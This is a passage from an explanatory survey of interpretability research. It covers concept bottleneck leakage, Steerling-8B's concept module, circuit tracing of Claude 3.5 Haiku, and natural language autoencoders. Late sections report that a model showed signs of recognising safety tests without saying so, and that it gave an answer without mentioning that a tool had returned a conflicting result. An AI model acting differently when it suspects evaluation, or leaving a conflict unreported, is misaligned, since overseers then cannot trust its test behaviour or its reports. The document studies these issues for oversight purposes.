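They also made heat maps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. They acknowledge that heat maps may not suit this purpose, but the way the birds were labelled may also explain the result. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. Any sign that a bird is a crow then predicts the black-wing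 label, and the network needn't use the wing. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that networks can learn to use the right part of the image if the concepts don't always occur together in the data.

Training the stages separately doesn't fully prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, leaving half odd and half even. Their two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct value was always "no", for odd and even digits alike. They trained the first stage on these concepts alone, then trained the second stage to tell odd from even using the first stage's scores. The second stage was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were useful because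 they vary with a digit's shape. A nine looks more like a four than a three does, so its "is a four" score might be 0.03 where the three's is 0.001.

One remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this lowered accuracy to about 50% on tasks where the concepts were uninformative. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a fairly small number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can encode a lot about the image.

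They also tested two remedies relevant to newer models. One is to add unlabelled slots to hold information that the listed concepts leave out. In their test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties held, but the model had labelled slots for only two. The correct values of those two allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999 because the labelled slots also carried information about the third property. Adding a third, unlabelled slot didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably represent the missing property and sometimes held information about the other two.

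The other remedy is to train the slots to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x².

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the reverse requirement, that the concept alone must be enough to predict a slot's contents. The lesion score in the example would fail, because you can't tell from "lesion: yes" whether the score is 0.95 or 0.85.

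### Concepts taken from a trained model

Someone has to choose the concepts and label the training images, and the list may omit something the task requires. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes a method that Antonio De Santis and colleagues presented in March 2026, which takes the concepts from a network already trained for the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into recurring features, extracts the most relevant ones.
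2. A language model that can process images describes each feature in words and marks which training images show it.
3. The researchers train a concept layer on these labels and insert it into the original network.
4. The network may use only five concepts for each prediction.

On tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than other concept bottleneck models but less accurate than ordinary networks. The limit of five keeps explanations short and is meant to keep out unwanted concepts. It can't guarantee this, because a single score was enough for leakage in the knee models. De Santis and colleagues leave leakage for future work. The names could also be wrong, because a language model wrote them after the original network had learned the features.

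### Guide Labs' case against post-hoc explanation

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a language model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters and a layer of named concepts just before its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, and all the results it reports are the company's own. One of the researchers, Julius Adebayo, also worked on the scrambled-weights test of heat maps.

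They argue that ordinary training rewards only correct predictions. It doesn't make activations divide into meaningful units, or make the output meaningful when part of the input is missing. Post-hoc methods are meant to recover such structure, so they depend on its existence. Madsen and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful explanation. *Agreement* means that the explanation's scores predict what happens when someone changes the input or the internal state. *Validity* means that training has prepared the model for such changes.

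Common methods can fail either condition. A linear classifier may find a concept in a model's activations, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Shapley values and similar methods may replace a word with random text or zeros, so the output partly reflects how the model handles strange input. Two equally accurate models can also have contradictory explanations, which is consistent with the Rashomon effect.

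This shows that post-hoc explanations aren't guaranteed to be correct, but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong. Madsen and colleagues accept that each post-hoc method can succeed in principle. For example, one correctly found, after training, that the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag. Built-in explanations aren't fully guaranteed either. Madsen and colleagues' definition of an *inherently interpretable* model also requires that each label accurately describe its internal variable and that the labelled variables account for enough of the prediction. Experiments are needed to determine whether Steerling-8B meets these two requirements.

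### A library of 33,732 concepts

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling-8B's main training used 1.2 trillion of them, far too many for people to label, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas:

1. A program split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages.
2. A language model gave each passage 10 to 15 free-form tags, which produced about 14 million different tags.
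3. A program sorted these into 80,000 clusters of similar tags and discarded about 17,000 that a language model rated as incoherent. The language model then named the rest.
4. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.
5. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to passages and labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

The labels became less relevant at each stage. A language model rated their relevance to the passages on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the merged concepts, and 2.94 for the smaller model's labels. Madsen and colleagues counted a score of 2 as a success, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present. People gave somewhat higher ratings than the language model on matched samples, but Steerling-8B still learned from many labels that were only loosely relevant.

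A language model can also give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the company checked the names with human annotators. For each of 100 concepts, the annotators received a list of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. They wrote their own name for the list and rated how clearly the words formed one concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, called 27% borderline and rejected 17%.

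In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the same word lists, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept nearby in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did at least as well as names written by people, which is good evidence that a language model can name such clusters. However, the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B. The study shows that the names fit the training labels, but Steerling-8B could still have learned something else from those labels.

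### An exact sum

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion language model*. In training, a program hides some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the rest. For each position, the network produces a list of activations h, and an ordinary model would multiply h by a set of weights W_y to get the score for token y. Steerling-8B's concept module first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε, where k = Σ kᵢKᵢ.

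Each known concept i has a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction Kᵢ. The part u has the same form, but its concepts are unknown: training finds them without labels, and there are three times as many of them. The remainder is ε. The score for token y then splits the same way:

score = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y.

If the direction for a football concept would add 5 points to the score for "goal" at full strength, it adds 4 points at a strength of 0.8. A user can list the concepts that added most to a passage of output.

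Training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens. The first compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels. These apply to whole passages, so the program combines the strengths at all the hidden positions t into

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ),

the chance that the concept appears at least once. Two positions with a strength of 0.5 give 0.75. The second loss trains u to supply whatever is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts. The third penalises correlation between k and u. To limit leakage, the program also replaces the model's known concepts with the correct ones, always at first and about half the time later on. This resembles Koh and colleagues' independent training.

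The sum is exact because Madsen and colleagues define the remainder ε as h − k − u. It would still be exact if every concept direction were random, so its exactness isn't evidence that the concepts matter or that their labels are right. The module also isn't a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense, because the remainder carries whatever the concepts leave out through to the output. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder, but performance suffered too much, so they instead switch parts of it off at random during training to make the model rely on it less.

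### How much passes through the unknown part

Madsen and colleagues report a *concept contribution* of 0.876. They compute it by adding the absolute values of a score's known and unknown parts, then dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all three parts, including the remainder. The remainder therefore accounts for about 12%, but the figure doesn't separate named concepts from unnamed ones. Three invented scores illustrate this.

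| Known | Unknown | Remainder | Score | Concept contribution | Known part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 5 | −5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.877 | 0.44 |

In the second row, nearly all of the score comes through concepts that nobody has named. In the third, the known and unknown parts cancel, so the score equals the remainder. All three rows fit the reported figure about equally well, so the figure can't be taken as the share of a prediction that a person could understand. To find that share, a user needs the known part alone, including its sign, which the model's design makes easy to calculate.

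### Whether a concept means what its label says

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the sum can be right even when a label is incomplete. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The sum would correctly show how much this variable added to a score, but the reader wouldn't learn that gender had played a part. The lesion score that carried information about the sticker has the same fault.

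Two of the model's safeguards, the extra unlabelled slots for unknown concepts and the penalty on correlation, resemble those that failed in Mahinpei and colleagues' tests. The penalty detects only linear relationships, and it compares the known part with the unknown part, so it doesn't target gender hidden inside "sports". The correlation it measures rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that the two parts had come to hold overlapping information.

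The loss on the concept labels is low, at 0.002, but it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, and only about eight of them apply to a typical passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. This loss alone therefore doesn't show that Steerling-8B detects the right concepts.

A better test is to examine the tokens that each concept's direction raises most. A language model rated how well these tokens matched the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Training did not directly require this match, so the result is evidence for the labels. But the test only measures how a concept affects the output and leaves open what activates it. For example, a direction that raises words about sport could still become active whenever a text mentions a man.

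Steering tests the labels in a similar way. To steer towards a concept, a program adds that concept's direction to the activations in the later layers while the model writes. Madsen and colleagues steered towards 72 randomly chosen concepts after the main training run, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
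| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering produced slightly more of the concept than a prompt did, but the text was much worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Even when the program added a concept's own direction, the part of the model that detects that concept didn't respond. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to training the model without such additions, and they included a steering phase in the shorter training run that followed.

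To suppress a concept, the program also lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept's direction would raise. It does not change the scores of tokens that the direction would lower, because subtracting the direction would raise them. Subtracting the direction for an academic publishing concept, for example, raised the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

An outside group could check the labels more directly by training a classifier to predict gender from the strength of the "sports" concept in texts that are equally about sport. If the classifier succeeded, the group could change only the gender in a text and see whether the strength of "sports" and the output also changed.

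### Tracing an output to its input and to training text

To attribute outputs to parts of the input, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, which researchers also apply to trained image networks. The baseline for Steerling-8B is the mask token that replaced hidden words throughout its training, so it represents a missing word more naturally than a black picture does a missing object. This makes the attributions more likely to be valid but doesn't guarantee it, because integrated gradients also uses blends of the mask and the real word, which never occur in training. A user can avoid these blends by masking the word and running the model again.

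To attribute output to training data, the program turns a passage of output into a list of numbers and retrieves the training passages with the most similar lists. Madsen and colleagues say this shows resemblance, not influence, so it doesn't answer the question that influence functions address. They add that the search reflects the model's own representation if the same network encodes both the output and the training text. In Steerling-8B, a different model encoded the training text, and another small network translates between the two encodings. The retrieved passages may still help a user check a fact, but removing them from the training data might not have changed the output.

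### The cost in performance

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison doesn't show how much the concepts themselves lower performance, because the models also differ in their data and in how they generate text. At the end of its main training run, Steerling-8B scored 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Madsen and colleagues blamed a training schedule that hid too many tokens. In a short trial with a different schedule and better data, the score rose to 41.6%.

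They isolated the cost better by training smaller models with and without the concept module, on the same data and across a thousandfold range of computing power. They did this for diffusion models and for *autoregressive* models, the usual kind, which predict one token after another. In each case they fitted the lowest loss at a given amount of computing power C to a curve of the form

loss = a · C^α.

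Adding concepts changed the exponent α from −0.060 to −0.070 for autoregressive models, and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. A more negative α means that models improve faster as they grow. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smallest models, where the concept module made up about 89% of the parameters and worsened performance. It makes up only about 4% of Steerling-8B. They conclude that adding concepts carries a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. As a check, they used the small models with concepts to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The prediction was 2.61, slightly below the actual value of 2.72.

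They also claim that models become easier to understand as they grow, since all four of their measures improved with computing power. The evidence at full size is mixed for the correlation between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 forecast from computing power alone but worse than the 0.62 forecast from model size and amount of data taken separately. The known and unknown parts of Steerling-8B therefore overlap much more than the second forecast predicted, and that forecast fitted the small diffusion models more closely.

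## How a language model finds the capital of Texas, traced inside the model

Most language models, unlike Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, have no named concepts built in. To find out how such a model reached an answer, researchers have to look for features in the finished network and work out how they affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic.

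Researchers gave a language model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might instead have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Both methods give the same output, so the researchers had to examine the activations between the input and the output to tell which one the model used.

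### Sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so a neuron that responds only to Texas is unlikely. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread across many neurons and shares them with other features.

A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network De Santis and colleagues used to find their concepts, tries to separate them. It turns an activation into a list of feature strengths and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The list is usually much longer than the activation, but only a few of its entries should be above zero at once. If h is the activation, fᵢ the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction, a typical training objective is to minimise

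‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalises feature strengths, which favours solutions with few active features.

Suppose a layer has just two neurons and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0) for Texas, (0, 1) for California and (0.6, 0.8) for state capitals. The activation (3, 4) equals both 3 × Texas + 4 × California and 5 × capitals. The penalty is 7λ for the two states and 5λ for capitals, so it favors capitals. That is a sensible guess if few features are usually active together, but the activation alone is not enough to confirm it.

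The features also come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and labels what they have in common. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, that they mislabelled features even in arithmetic, where they could check every case. They thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, such as 7 + 8, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

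### A replacement model with readable parts

A list of features at each layer doesn't show how the model gets from one layer's features to the next. In a *transformer*, the usual design for a language model, attention layers move information between tokens, and layers called *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) process it at each token. Researchers call the set of components responsible for a behaviour a *circuit*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that a sparse autoencoder's features typically combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so circuits traced through an MLP can become unmanageably large. They instead studied *transcoders*, which take an MLP's input and predict its output using sparse features, and so imitate the MLP's computation, not just its result.

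Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let xₗ be the activations that the features of layer l read and yₗ the true output of that layer's MLP. The transcoder computes the feature strengths aₗ and the predicted output ŷₗ as

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ), ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ,

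where the sum runs over layer l and every earlier layer k. The matrices E and D hold the weights for reading and writing, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ),

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the overall size of what feature i writes. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature costs about λ however strong it is.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

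The researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions to make a *replacement model* built from features they could try to label. They tested a replacement model of a smaller, 18-layer language model on texts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top choice matched the original's half the time.

That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so researchers build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes how this model keeps the original MLP outputs by adding the transcoder's errors back to its predictions. The model also fixes the attention patterns at their values in the original model. Its outputs then match the original model's exactly on that prompt, but they match because the error terms make up the difference, much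 as the remainder does in Steerling-8B. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

### The attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the likely outputs and the errors. The connection from a source s to a target t has the value

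aₛ · wₛₜ,

the strength of the source times the weight between them. With attention fixed, the input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming connections. Here is an invented example for a feature that promotes the word "Austin":

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Say a capital | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Error | | | 2 |

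The total is 8, of which readable features account for 6.

A real graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the nodes and connections that have little effect on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals, including "Austin". A more direct path runs from the Dallas features to "Austin", bypassing the Texas features. The replacement model therefore seems to reach the answer in two steps and also to use a memorised link.

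### Swapping Texas for California

The graph describes a replacement model, so it provides only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed activations in the original model. They had fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring any effects.

The researchers first suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual strength. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly changed the "Texas" features. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

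To swap Texas for California, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This intervention test could have failed. If the Texas features had existed only in the transcoder, or had played no part in choosing the capital, the original model would probably have kept answering "Austin" or written something incoherent. A test on the replacement model would have been much weaker evidence, because the two models can respond differently to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects in the two models were similar one layer after the change, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences compounded over the following layers.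 Some effects on intermediate features match the graph automatically because of how the researchers apply the change, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's final output.

The transcoder has a known bias. It can collapse a chain of steps into one, because a feature can write to every later layer. On an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. Independent researchers found, in a toy network whose steps were known, that the sparsity penalty can encourage this collapse. Such an error would hide an intermediate step such as Texas rather than invent one, so the bias doesn't undermine the Texas step.

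The swap doesn't show how much the answer normally depends on the Texas features. The researchers chose how strongly to suppress and activate features, and they sometimes had to intervene more strongly when they swapped in places that aren't US states. A strong intervention could override a direct link from Dallas to Austin that usually matters a great deal. The California features might also promote "Sacramento" whatever the prompt asks for. One could check this by repeating the swap on a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The answer should be Los Angeles if the features represent California rather than just promoting "Sacramento".

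### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the researchers think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace a path back beyond one. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with two scores. The *completeness score* is the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors, and the *replacement score* counts only whole paths from prompt to output that avoid errors. A representative graph from a transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Errors compound along a path. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features, only 64% of the influence is free of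 errors after two steps, and 33% after five. In one case, a user asked for malware in deliberately scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. When asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the model answered with option B. The graph traces this answer to features that respond to text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The graphs also omit features that other features have switched off, unless someone adds them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. A graph of an invented answer would normally not show that these features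 had failed to activate.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. For example, if the path through Texas and the direct path each add 5 points to the score for "Austin", and the model outputs "Austin" at 4 points or more, either path alone is enough to produce the answer.

| Paths kept | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | Austin |
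| Through Texas only | 5 | Austin |
| Direct only | 5 | Austin |
| Neither | 0 | something else |

The path through Texas and the direct path can each produce the right output alone, so removing only one of them doesn't change the answer. Researchers will conclude that the model reasons in two steps if they keep only the path through Texas, or that it memorised the answer if they keep only the direct path.

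*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that more than one explanation fit the same small network at every stage of analysis. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network perfectly in tests that intervened on its activations. So even a perfect result in an intervention test may fit more than one account of the process.

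The problem doesn't seem to disappear in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) presents evidence of it in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether circuits made of features, like the one for Dallas, have as many alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines three families of language models on questions that need two facts, as the Dallas prompt does. It tests every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving the same neurons values from other inputs.

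Some of the variety may arise because the usual methods return one circuit per task, although a model may handle different examples of the task by different mechanisms, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out. Circuits from different versions of one task sometimes overlapped little and worked poorly on each other's examples. An attribution graph avoids mixing mechanisms from different examples because it covers a single prompt, but a finding about Dallas then has to be checked separately for Oakland, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Results also depend on the size of a circuit's components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large parts, such as whole layers, were consistent across examples of a task, but were largely the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but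 varied from one example to the next.

The swap remains good evidence that a representation of Texas can affect the answer, but it can't show that the model finds Austin only through that representation. Lindsey and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they found parallel paths in almost every prompt they examined.

### Putting an activation into words

Even when the method works, a trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand a graph. In May 2026 Anthropic presented a tool whose output anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the sparse autoencoder's list of feature strengths with a few short paragraphs of English. The procedure has four steps:

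1. A program takes an activation h from one layer of the model under study, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z.
3. A second copy, cut off after the same layer, reads only the description and produces an activation R(z). This is the *reconstructor*.
4. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

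The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer generates several descriptions, and those that lead to a smaller error receive a higher reward.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

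Plain copies of the model produced nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting from the initial style helped keep the descriptions readable, which the training objective doesn't itself require. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score rose.

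### A rhyme and replies in Russian

Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote a second line ending in that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the verbalizer's description at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

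They tested this by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two activations. They then changed the model's activation at the line break to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". It worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

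The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made the model more likely to write that word without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it background instructions with a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always answered with an even number. They then edited the description of an activation near the formula so that it described a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation, although the edit named no particular number. But the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

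The descriptions have also helped to find a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, an obvious cue, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and rarely named other foreign languages. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not, and they later found such examples in the training data.

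This is probably the most convincing case, because anyone with access to the data can inspect the malformed examples, even if the descriptions that led to them are unreliable. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they caused the behaviour.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem.

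### Signs that the model suspects a test

Anthropic also wants to know whether a model recognises safety tests, because it might behave better in them than in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the model as aware of a test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to one. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations.

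Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction they had linked to testing, and fell when they pushed them the other way. They warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. On a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own text did.

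### Identifying an activation without describing it

The descriptions often contain false statements. In the rhyme case, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. They also note that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

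Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that the training objective causes the problem. The reconstructor needs a description that identifies the right activation, but the description doesn't have to be true. In their example, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and its description lists those words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, the score is the same whether the added claim is true, false or left out.

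Suppose, as an extreme case, that the verbalizer always writes "California" for a Texas activation and "Texas" for a California one. The reconstructor trains alongside it and learns to reverse the swap, so it reconstructs every activation perfectly even though every description is false. The Dallas experiment would reveal the swap, because activating the features labelled "California" would make the model answer "Austin".

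Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice or order of words. These tests wouldn't detect the swapped states, because a faithful paraphrase repeats any false statement in the original.

Šekrst and Geld also deleted individual claims about the text. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false ones. They conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do better only because they are usually closer. They add that the rate of false claims stayed about level during training, though it should have fallen if the objective penalised them.

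The editing experiments are the best reply to this objection. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, so the words had some connection to what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The experiment does not show whether the activation holds a belief about rewards or just a representation of the instructions.

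### Starting from false summaries

Independent researchers have tested how much the descriptions depend on the starting summaries. They used Anthropic's code to train natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one run, every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from the descriptions within 100 steps, so irrelevant additions to the summaries don't necessarily survive training.

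In another run, Claude had to write false summaries. A language model then compared the finished descriptions with the original texts and judged each claim.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained at the end | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one produced descriptions with about ten times as many true claims as the other's. With ordinary summaries, the descriptions became less accurate as reconstruction improved. These results come close to directly demonstrating Šekrst and Geld's point.

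The results may not carry over fully to Anthropic's larger models. The researchers used little training data, and even their better autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. That one was right in 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details. The false summaries also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

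### Checking the descriptions

Šekrst and Geld want each description to separate the part that identifies an activation from the part that says what it does. They would treat the second part as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test, and publish the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error in claims about the model. They also propose a test, based on the rhyme experiment, that takes fairly few resources. Researchers edit only the claim about what the activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, they can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

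Such checks are hard to apply widely because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The check is hardest for claims such as "the model believes this is a test". Šekrst and Geld note that an activation that only registers artificial wording would also respond to more realistic prompts and to the other changes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made. As with the lesion and the sticker, researchers need cases that separate the belief from the reaction to wording, such as real conversations that look like tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included some real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round the model's safeguards, which can resemble safety tests. Few of these counted as showing awareness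 of a test, which is some evidence that the descriptions reflect more than a suspicious-looking prompt. This doesn't settle whether the activation is a belief, and researchers have no record of a deployed model's beliefs to check the description against.

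## Written reasoning that leaves out the hint the model used

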